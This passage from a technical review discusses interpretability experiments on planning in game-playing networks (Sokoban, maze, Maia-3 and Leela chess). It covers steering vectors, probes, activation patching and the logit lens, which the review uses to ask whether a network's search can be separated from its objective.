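The random vectors did surprisingly well in the Agent-Shortcut levels. At layer 3, the standard deviation of their success rate across five sets of vectors was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have worked quite often. Disrupting the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent take the only other one. The Box-Shortcut result at layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

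The experimenters marked only the start of the long route and the agent worked out the rest, so its planner can complete a plan that someone else has started. But the intervention changed only the agent's route to the target, not the target itself. An agent that had acquired a preference for long routes would also take them in new levels without marked squares. The earlier experiment in which the agent chose the longer of two routes has the same limitation, because both routes led to the same target.

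Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found more direct signs that an agent keeps its original way of evaluating plans after being steered towards a worse one. When they stopped steering it, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

Their method was more precise than adding a whole vector. If *h* is the activations on a square and *p* is the probe's vector for a direction, the probe's score for that direction is *h* · *p*. They added just enough of *p* to raise the score to a chosen level α:

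*h*(new) = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *h* · *p*) / |*p*|²

With α = 30, a score of 12 rises to 30 and a score of 35 doesn't change. The intervention also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

Steering a box in a given direction worked in 49.3% of 24,000 cases from hard levels. The researchers noticed that it seemed to work only when the new direction didn't lead to an obvious deadlock, so they tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. By this measure, the success rate was 82.5%.

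The agent might resist the last push needed to put a box against the left wall, because that push usually creates a deadlock under the original objective. The researchers suggest another explanation. They edited the activations only at the square where the box, agent or target was, so the activations at other squares still held the old plan and may have conflicted with the new one. Editing the activations along the whole route would show whether the agent resists deadlocks or just received contradictory information.

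### Extending the planner's reach

Weight steering, which scales the network's kernels, lets the agent solve levels up to 40 × 40. It helps the same planner find longer routes to the same kind of target, without directly changing the plan or the goal. The network's final block accepts only 10 × 10 grids, so to run the network on large boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that block with a 135-parameter probe, which chose the same action as the original block 77.9% of the time. The planner can therefore drive a different output, which is a useful kind of modularity, but retargeting requires changing the goal the planner pursues.

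The method is also brittle. The factor of 1.4 that left the plan stuck in a loop is the same one that, according to the paper's main text, stabilises longer paths. On much larger boards the marks fade again even with steering. Scaling all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. Changing these kernels to install a new objective might therefore damage the search before the new objective took effect.

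### The target signal

None of these Sokoban experiments edited the signal that marks the targets. The closest test was by Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), who trained a probe for the agent's next target and used it to steer the agent. This changed the agent's action as intended in only 4.6% of cases on average, or 13.2% under the more generous count. The probe may not have found the signal that the agent uses, since its F1 score was only 54.3%, compared with 86.4% for the probe that predicts box directions. Even a successful test would have changed only which existing target came next, not what counts as a target. The researchers also trained a probe for the value of each plan, which would have been an obvious thing to edit, but they couldn't find a representation of it.

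Some evidence suggests that moving the goal would redirect the agent. Bush and colleagues trained their agent only on levels with four boxes and targets, but it still formed plans connecting boxes to targets in levels with five or six of each. It also formed plans when the agent was missing from the board, although it sometimes forgot these plans later. So the planner takes its destinations from the picture and works on unfamiliar pictures.

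Moving the destinations inside the network is harder. Editing the entity channels alone would leave the encoder starting routes from the old targets. Editing the encoder's output would avoid this conflict but reveal little more than redrawing the level. Because the encoder is linear, adding the pattern for a target at one square and subtracting it at another gives exactly the output that a redrawn level would give. Edits deeper in the network would be more informative, and results on the redrawn level set an upper limit on how well they could work.

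The new marks would also have to change during play. Bush and colleagues saw the agent plan to push two boxes to the same target and then send one elsewhere, which suggests that it accounts for a target being full. If an experimenter marked a square by the left wall and didn't change the mark after a box arrived, the agent might try to push a second box there.

### Moving the goal in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues had already edited a goal signal in another game in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a network with 15 convolutional layers that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

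About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels track where the cheese is. Replacing their activations with those from a different maze sometimes changed the network's most likely move at the junction where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else that affects the move.

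Mini and colleagues then set just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, in one of these channels, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. For a path of four moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.68. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the chosen square scored higher than either edit.

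These scores are less impressive than they look. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the network would follow a ten-move path without a mistake only about 2.6% of the time. The averages also combine easy and hard target squares. Steering got harder the further a square was from the path to the top-right corner, because the network's other goal still drew it toward that corner.

Another edit shows why it is hard to tell whether such interventions change what a network pursues. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, took the difference in activations, and subtracted it during play. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese. But it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there, so the edit seems more likely to have hidden the cheese from the network than to have removed its goal of reaching it. Adding the difference instead didn't make the network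 more likely to go to the cheese. A similar vector for the top-right corner had an effect only when added, which made the network more likely to go to that corner.

The maze experiments show that redirection can succeed in a network where nobody has demonstrated search. A thermostat can be redirected to a new temperature without comparing plans for heating the room, and a maze network could similarly learn local rules that move it towards wherever the cheese signal is strongest. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese helped predict whether the network would go there, even after controlling for the number of steps. This suggests that the network relies partly on such rules, because someone planning a route should consider the number of steps rather than the straight-line distance through walls.

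This result concerns which goal the network chose, so the network might still search for a path after choosing. The later Sokoban studies examined how an agent plans, and Taufeeque and colleagues point out that earlier work on mazes and similar games had found representations of concepts without analysing the learned algorithm. The Sokoban researchers found something like a search, which the maze experiments had not shown, but they didn't move its goal as the maze researchers had.

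### A chess network with a skill setting

A network can also be trained with an adjustable target from the start. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a network trained to predict the moves of human players at different levels. Maia-3 takes an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, as one of its inputs. A beginner and a club champion often play different moves in the same position, so the right answer in training depended on the rating.

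Maia-3 represents a rating *k* as a mixture of two learned vectors:

*e*(*k*) = γ · *e*(weak) + (1 − γ) · *e*(strong), with γ = (5000 − *k*) / 5000

The weak vector gets 86% of the weight at a rating of 700 and 50% at a rating of 2500. Changing the rating moves the input along a straight line and doesn't alter any of the network's weights.

To find out what this does inside the network, Litman removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. Attention heads move information between squares, and Maia-3 has 16 in each of its eight layers. He measured how much each removal changed the network's score for a move, then calculated an average depth by weighting the layer numbers by these changes. If only removals in layers 2 and 6 changed the score, by totals of 3 and 1, the average depth would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3.

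The average depth increased with every step up in rating. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, it rose by 0.88 layers for moves where a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in an early layer contributed about equally at all ratings, while two deeper heads became four to eight times more important for the knight attacks. Greater confidence in good moves can't explain the whole effect, because the depth also increased for blunders, to which the network assigned lower probability at higher ratings.

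So one simple signal, the rating, can change a trained network's target and reorganise much of the computation behind its moves, rather than just filter a list of moves at the end. This supports the earlier point that an evaluation could be replaceable even if its effects are spread through many layers. It also fits the argument that networks learn to take a goal as an input when the goal varies during training. The DRC agent's objective never varied during its training.

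But nobody gave Maia-3 a new objective after training. Choosing a rating is more like redrawing a Sokoban level, because the network learned to use that input during training. The rating adjusts playing strength and can't specify a goal such as keeping pawns until move 40. Litman also didn't show that the network looks ahead. If a higher rating made it look further ahead, we might expect a bigger shift in layer depth for longer checkmates. Relative to the best other move, the shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of his results come from a single model size, and his account of what the individual heads do is tentative.

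### The missing experiment

A full test needs an agent that searches and an objective that could not be set by redrawing the level. The DRC agent is the best candidate, and using as few pushes as possible would be a suitable objective. For example, suppose a box can reach its target with 3 pushes and 14 walking steps, or with 7 pushes and 2 walking steps. The training reward favours the second plan, because it takes 9 steps instead of 17 and so loses 0.8 less. Under the new objective, the first plan is better because it uses fewer pushes.

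Nobody knows which activations would have to change to redirect the agent, so experimenters would need to search for them without retraining the planner. They could add one adjustable number to each of the 96 channels, the same on every square and in every level, and tune these numbers for the new objective on a set of practice levels while freezing all the network's weights. Ninety-six numbers are far too few to store routes for levels the agent has never seen, so any skill it showed in new levels would have to come from the existing planner. If this failed, they could allow more changes, for example to the kernels between channels, and record how many were necessary. Planning would be much closer to separable from evaluation if redirecting the agent took 96 new numbers than if it took half a million.

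Competent behaviour would mean solving about as many new levels as before, using close to the minimum number of pushes found by an ordinary search program. The most informative levels would be those where the plan with the fewest pushes differs from the plan with the fewest steps. The changes should be in place from the start of each level, because the agent can be slow to drop an existing plan. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes ignored the new route.

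The experimenters should also check that the agent still searches. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks the corridor to another box and target. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra thinking time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed three thinking steps to do the same when the corridor was 14 squares long. If the modified agent uses the original planner, it should need more time for longer corridors. If it has instead learned a simple habit of avoiding certain pushes, it will probably block the corridor less often without searching, and the corridor's length won't affect how much time it needs.

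To rule out disruption, the experimenters should tune a second set of 96 numbers for the opposite trade-off, where walking is penalized and pushes are not. A damaged agent might use fewer pushes because it gave up early, so they should compare the two versions only on levels that both solve. The first set should reduce pushes and increase walking, and the second should do the reverse. Random numbers of the same size would be a useful extra check if the experimenters try many sets, since the random vectors in the Agent-Shortcut levels gave such different results. General damage could accidentally cause one of these changes, but it is very unlikely to cause both, each with the intended set of numbers, while the agent keeps solving levels.

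## How the Leela chess network looks ahead

Researchers have shown that in some positions Leela's policy network works out moves beyond the next one, and they have found several of the parts that do this, though nobody has mapped Leela's planning as thoroughly as the DRC agent's. It is much less clear whether those parts could also work out lines that are bad in ordinary chess, which a new objective might require.

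### A token for every square

Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models. A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments, and Leela treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. The version Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and after each layer it holds 768 activations for every square.

Each layer has 24 attention heads. For every receiving square, a head assigns a weight to each of the 64 squares and gathers information from them in proportion to those weights. One head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, and the whole network has about 1.5 million.

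The policy head scores a move using only the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Information the network has computed about later moves can affect the score only if it reaches one of those squares. The value head uses the whole board. It reduces each square's activations to 32 numbers and uses all 2,048 to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

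Researchers testing for internal look-ahead leave out the engine's tree search, so any look-ahead has to happen in one pass through the network's layers. The policy network is still a strong player without search. A bot using a slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Unlike the DRC agent, the network carries no plan over from one move to the next. The original network takes earlier board positions as input, but Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to work without them, so that they could alter a board without making up earlier positions to match.

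### Choosing the puzzles

Many chess positions don't require look-ahead. To find some that probably do, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them using a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, meaning that the weak network gave it a probability of at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

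This filter favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The main effects were weaker in the other 17%, so the results may apply more to sacrifices than to chess in general.

The researchers also used the weak network to choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred boards by adding one pawn, removing one pawn or moving one other piece. They looked for changes that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely affected the weak network. If a change matters a lot to a strong player and hardly at all to a weak one, the reason probably takes some calculation to find.

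### One puzzle, layer by layer

In the knight puzzle described earlier, Black's capture on g6 opens the h-file, and White's rook gives checkmate along it from h4. The altered board differs on h6, a square the rook's check must cross, so the sacrifice no longer works.

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how much the log odds of the knight move fell. In early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, h4 became important, and in late layers g6 had the largest effect.

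Information seems to travel from h6 to h4 to g6. An obstacle on h6 changes what a rook on h4 can achieve, and that changes whether the knight should go to g6. The rook hasn't yet reached h4, so that square probably wouldn't matter so much unless the network was taking the rook's move into account.

The same pattern appeared across all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

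When the opponent moved to a separate square, that square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Alternatively, erasing the opponent's best reply might not matter because it wouldn't make White's first move any worse.

These results also bear on evaluation. In the knight puzzle, Black's pawn can capture the knight and the rook can reach h4 on both boards, but the line ends in checkmate on only one. So the activations on h4 must differ because of how the line turns out. They might record that the rook's move works, or the network might represent the rook's move only when it works. Patching can't distinguish between these possibilities, and only in the first case could the network represent a line and judge it separately.

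### Heads that connect the moves

Look-ahead can influence the knight's move only if information on h4 reaches g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

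Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. That is a large effect for one number out of 1.5 million, but the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so there are probably other routes as well. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together did much less damage, except when the first two moves landed on different squares, where it did more.

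Other heads seem to help the network work out what a future move would achieve. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers found 22 heads that follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook, out of 360. In a rook head, for example, a square gathers information mainly from squares a rook's move away.

The researchers tested what these piece-movement heads do using puzzles with lines longer than three moves. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to the square the rook had come from. The network could still represent the rook's move but would have trouble working out its consequences. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

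The piece-movement heads look like part of a transition model, because the squares a rook can reach from h4 don't depend on what the player wants. L12H12 is harder to classify, because it might carry the rook's move, a judgement about that move, or both.

The third line of evidence is the probe mentioned earlier, which found the third move's target square with 92% accuracy. Its design copies L12H12. If *h*₁ is the activations on the first move's target square and *h*(*y*) those on another square *y*, the probe gives *y* the score

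(*U* *h*(*y*)) · (*V* *h*₁) + *c*,

where the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c* are learned. The square with the highest score is the probe's answer, and a second probe of the same kind finds the square the piece will come from. The first probe has to know the first move before it can find the third, which makes it useful for a test described below.

### Longer lines

Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's target square affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move's effect was small, and a probe could find its target square only slightly better in Leela than in a random network. The network therefore seems able to look ahead about seven moves at most in one pass.

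Cruz also found that the mechanism depends heavily on which squares the moves share. The head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square of the player's first move and the player then moves elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. It also responds to the same pattern in moves three to five, and there is weaker evidence that it does so in moves five to seven. A few patterns don't fit this account.

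L12H12 exists in only one layer, but it applies the same weights to every pair of squares, so Leela can use it for several stages of a line at once. Leela can therefore reuse a mechanism without being recurrent, at least when the steps don't depend on each other's results. This bears on Vendrov's argument that a transformer would need a new copy of a routine for every nested use.

Cruz also found that L12H12 plays a larger part when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't. This would be surprising if the heads only passed along moves, so they may be carrying judgements as well. But mating attacks may involve different pieces and squares from other tactics, which could explain the difference without any judgement.

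### Two lines at once

Cruz's experiment with two competing lines is the best evidence that Leela represents more than one line of play. The attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information from the third move to the first in each line independently. It also did this for the correct line in puzzles where the network preferred the other, provided the squares fitted the head's usual pattern.

However, the lines may not compete inside the network. Disrupting one often raised the probability of the other, but this could happen even if the network scored them independently, because the policy head converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, three moves with scores of 2, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 47%, 47% and 6%. Lowering the second score to 0 raises the first move's probability to about 79%, even though the first move's score is still 2.

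In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this kind of independence. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network that also has 15 layers. To make its computations readable, they trained replacement layers that approximate the originals using features, each meant to represent something recognisable. For example, one feature is active on squares with an enemy knight, and another on squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. Each replacement layer has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any given square.

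For each of the network's top two moves in a position, they selected the 100 features with the most influence on that move. They then measured the overlap between the two sets by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets.

| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Network strongly prefers one move | 1.63% | about 3 |
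| Top two moves nearly equal | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |

Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the average effects were 67.1% and 1.8%, respectively.

Leela seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel and compare them at the end, unlike the DRC agent, in which rival routes suppress each other as they grow. That could make it easier to change how Leela compares moves, but not necessarily how it assesses each one, since the old objective could influence every step of the assessment.

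### Facts and judgements in a single position

Lin and colleagues also traced how BT4 assesses individual moves. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8%.

The mate works because a white bishop protects h7 and Black's rook doesn't defend it. The feature for squares defended by an enemy rook is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, and later features for queen attacks on h7 weakened or disappeared. The network therefore seems to represent a fact about the board and base its judgement of the move on it.

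This is encouraging for separability, because the squares a rook defends are the same whatever the players want. But other features combine facts about the position with their importance in ordinary chess. One marks positions where a check forces the player to lose a rook or queen. A network with a new objective might still need to detect the check, but losing the piece might no longer matter.

The researchers also tried to explain why the network undervalues the mate. Removing the feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 raised the mating move's probability to 90.6%, almost the same as removing the pawn from the board. They argue that this pawn makes the network rate White's defence as secure and therefore undervalue the immediate win. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pawn's effect. Weakening a feature that is active when queens can be exchanged, which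 they regard as one of the links between the pawn and the undervalued mate, raised the mating move's probability by only 3.6 percentage points.

They also examined a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4. A group of features for rook attacks was active on h4, and another feature passed information from there to g6. This agrees well with what Jenner and colleagues found in the older network. The names of the features suggest that h4 stores the rook's attack as well as its destination, though this is only one example. The replacement layers also leave out some of what the original layers compute, so the analysis could miss other information stored on h4.

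### Unfamiliar positions

If look-ahead is a general ability, it should still work in positions unlike those in training. None of these Leela studies tested this systematically, but other researchers have used Chess960 to test similar transformers that play without search. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on each side's back row at the start. The aim is still checkmate, so a player needs no new evaluation, but memorised openings are of little use.

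Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that one such network drops from a rating of 2750 in standard chess to nearly amateur level in Chess960, but they give no measurements of this drop. Their experiment used probes for six strategic concepts, such as a knight on a secure advanced square. With their most accurate method, probes trained on standard positions were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960 positions. Some of that loss could reflect differences between the datasets, since the 240 Chess960 positions came from another source.

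In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's moves and measured its playing strength against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Its relative rating fell from 88 in standard chess to −110 in Chess960. A drop of that size would lower a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 24%. Against humans and other bots on Lichess, its ratings were similar in the two games, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960.

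The researchers suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and so get weaker in Chess960 too, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. If they are right, the matches against Stockfish are the better measure, and the network loses a good deal of strength without collapsing. The loss doesn't show that look-ahead failed, because the network may have judged the positions less accurately or may never have looked ahead much.

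Mészáros and colleagues found a larger gap between knowing the rules and playing well when they tested the network on stranger boards, with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone king. The network made legal moves 90.2% of the time, but only 13.8% of its moves were among Stockfish's top ten. If White had about 70 legal moves, a random legal move would be in the top ten about as often. With so many pieces, there may be many good moves outside the top ten, so the 13.8% figure probably understates the quality of the network's play. Still, its knowledge of how pieces move carried over much better than its knowledge of which moves to choose.

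They also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture every white piece to win. This is close to a new objective, but nobody adjusted the network for it. The network finished last in its tournament and won only a minority of its games as Black. Those wins are weak evidence that it adapted to the new goal, because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too. A variant that penalised captures would be a harder test.

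### Lines the network rejects

Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles that Leela solves, so the third moves their probe learned to find all belonged to lines that the network already rated highly. Their results therefore can't show whether Leela also works out sensible continuations for bad moves, as a general-purpose generator of lines should.

Cruz's two-line puzzles extend this only a little. Both first moves needed a probability of at least 30%, and one had to be correct. Sandmann and colleagues found look-ahead along lines that the network ends up not playing, but those were still winning lines.

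The overlap measurements by Lin and colleagues include some rejected moves. In positions where the network gave one move a much higher probability than the others, the lead over the runner-up was at least 80 percentage points, so the runner-up had a probability of at most 10%. But their method selects the 100 most influential features for any move, so finding a set for the runner-up doesn't show that the network calculated what would follow it. The features might only record that the move loses a piece.

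None of these studies tested whether the network represents the continuation of a move it considers bad. A first test could use the altered boards that Jenner and colleagues made. In the knight puzzle, the obstacle on h6 makes the sacrifice a mistake, and Leela gives it a probability of less than 10%. An experimenter could give the probe g6 as the first move and check whether it predicts h4 as the third.

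If the probe succeeds, that would suggest that the network represents the line even though it rejects it. The experimenter would first have to rule out that the probe has only learned which squares usually go together in sacrifices. She could include positions where the best continuation of a bad first move lands on a less typical square. If the probe fails, the network might never have formed the line, might have dropped it early, or might store rejected lines differently. Training a new probe on rejected lines and testing it after every layer would help distinguish these possibilities.

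Evidence that the network scores whole lines is even more limited. The policy head scores every legal first move, but that score needn't come from rating the line that follows. Lin and colleagues found features in BT4's last layer that are active across the chessboard when the predicted result is very good or very bad for the player. These features rate the current position rather than a line, and they appear too late to guide look-ahead in earlier layers. Earlier layers may have similar features, since the researchers list only a selection. They don't report changing a value feature to see whether the network chose a different move.

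### Whether look-ahead reaches the value head

The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found takes place in the shared body of the network, so both the policy head and the value head could use it. But they measured its effect only on the policy output, and used the value output only to help choose altered boards. Cruz also measured effects on moves, and Lin and colleagues traced only the policy output. It is therefore unknown whether the signal on h4 affects the network's estimate of who will win.

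Jenner and colleagues could repeat their patching on h4 and record the value head's estimate along with the probability of the knight move. The best puzzles would be ones where White is losing without the sacrifice, since otherwise the estimate might stay high for other reasons. If the estimate fell sharply, that would show that the value head depends on the same look-ahead as the policy head.

Blocking attention head L12H12 would show whether the policy and value heads get this information by the same route. The policy head needs it on one of the knight's two squares, but the value head reads every square and could use what is on h4 directly. If blocking L12H12 made the network less likely to choose the winning knight move but didn't change its estimate that White is winning, that would suggest the routes are different. An experimenter who wanted to change how the network judges lines would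 then have to intervene before the routes divide, or change both.

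## When Leela finds the winning move and plays another

Leela's policy network sometimes seems to find a winning line and then select a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of chess puzzles where this happens. If the look-ahead succeeds in these puzzles and a separate mechanism overrides its result, an experimenter could try to change that mechanism without changing the look-ahead.

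### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's policy head normally takes the last layer's activations as input. To find out which move it would rank highest at an earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues ran the network as usual up to that layer, set the output of every later attention and feed-forward step to zero, and passed the result to the policy head. This technique, called the logit lens, works because each step in a transformer adds its output to a running total for each square. Without the later additions, the policy head receives roughly the total from the earlier layer.

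Leela's design complicates this, because the network also rescales the total after every addition:

*h*(new) = normalise(2.34 · *h* + *s*)

Here *h* stands for the activations on a square and *s* for the output of the attention or feed-forward step. Normalising brings the numbers to a standard average and spread, then multiplies them by learned factors and adds learned constants. The researchers kept the later layers' factors, because the policy head was trained on activations scaled by them, but left out the constants. This choice matters little, since keeping the constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

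Training a small decoder for each layer might give more accurate readings. But these decoders are usually trained to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layers and that output.

The researchers tested how well each layer's choices play in a tournament, with 400 games for every pair of layers. Leela's layers are numbered 0 to 14.

| Policy read after | Rating |
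|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Play improves slowly through the middle of the network, and the last three layers provide 60% of the total gain. Jenner and colleagues found that an attention head in layer 12, L12H12, carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square.

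### Forgotten puzzles

In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows how the probabilities of four moves change through the network.

| Policy read after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
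| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Layer 14 | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

After layer 12, the mating move has almost all the probability. Two layers later, the most probable move is a queen retreat to c8, which leaves Black losing by the equivalent of nearly five pawns.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right first move ranks first at some earlier layer of Leela but not in the final output. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles among about 900,000 from Lichess. They filtered the puzzles with a much weaker network, as in the original look-ahead experiments. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves when shown the position before it, so Leela could finish the line once the first move had been played. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the line involves a sacrifice, meaning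 that the player's material falls below its starting level at some point.

The researchers took the same readings from four other Leela networks of various sizes and saw forgetting in all four. Each lost some solutions that its earlier layers had found.

### Whether the look-ahead still works

An early lead for the right move is poor evidence that the network has calculated anything. In the f1 puzzle, the mating capture already leads after layer 0, but the losing capture on h2 is second. The first layer probably just favours captures with the queen, and one of them happens to be right. The change at layer 12 looks more like calculation, because the losing capture drops from 23.3% to 3.3% while the winning one gains.

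The pattern differs in other puzzles. In one, a pawn check that wins the opponent's queen has a probability of only 0.8% after layer 12, then jumps to 41.9% after layer 13 and falls back to 11.2% in the output. The right move takes the lead only after most of the network has run, so an early bias toward some type of move can't explain its lead.

To test for look-ahead directly, Sandmann and colleagues used the forgotten puzzles to repeat the three experiments by Jenner and colleagues. The network's output gives another move the highest probability, but the right move usually keeps some, so they could still measure how much an intervention lowers the right move's log odds.

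Patching showed that the third move's target square mattered in the middle layers and the first move's target square mattered in later layers, as in solved puzzles. Look-ahead counted as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. It was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that could be tested this way.

In attention head L12H12, zeroing the single weight from the third move's square to the first move's lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, it cut the mating move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of puzzles, zeroing this weight had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

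In the forgotten puzzles, a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers had to give the probe the right first move, since the network chooses another. Probes trained on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may exist because their third moves are harder to guess.

These experiments show that the network usually represents the winning line, but not whether that line is why an earlier layer chose the right move. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13, and cut the L12H12 weight. The right move fell from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other weights instead. A head in layer 13, which Cruz had also linked to look-ahead, partly makes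 up for the loss of L12H12. Cutting the matching weight in both heads raised the figure to 44.4%.

Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the earlier choice in a substantial minority of these puzzles, and perhaps in many more, because the information can also travel by other routes. But these 2,068 puzzles are only about a quarter of the full set. The evidence that look-ahead produced the early lead is weaker for the rest, and some of them probably resemble layer 0's lucky capture.

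### What happens in the last layer

Each layer of Leela has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so it must lose its lead in the final feed-forward step. That step can only reweigh the information each square already holds, not gather more about the line from other squares.

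The network usually replaces the right move with a cautious one. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. In one example, White can win the queen by sacrificing a rook on g7. The network gives that move a probability of 80.7% after layer 12 but only 31.6% in the output, where a king move gets 53.0%.

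To check whether the late layers favour safe play in general, Sandmann and colleagues used an old version of Stockfish whose evaluation adds up hand-written terms such as king safety and threats. For each legal move *m*, they calculated how much it changes a term *c*, written Δ*c*(*m*). They then averaged these changes using the probabilities that a layer gives to the moves:

Δ*c*(layer) = Σ *p*(*m*) · Δ*c*(*m*)

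Suppose one move lowers the safety of the player's king by 40 points and another raises it by 10. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% scores 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 10 = −25. If a later layer gives them 20% and 80%, it scores 0, so the measure shows a shift towards safety.

Across 10,000 positions from games between computers, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent and exposed the enemy king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. This caution presumably helps in most of these positions, but it fails in puzzles because people choose puzzles that have a surprising, forcing solution.

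### Steering against caution

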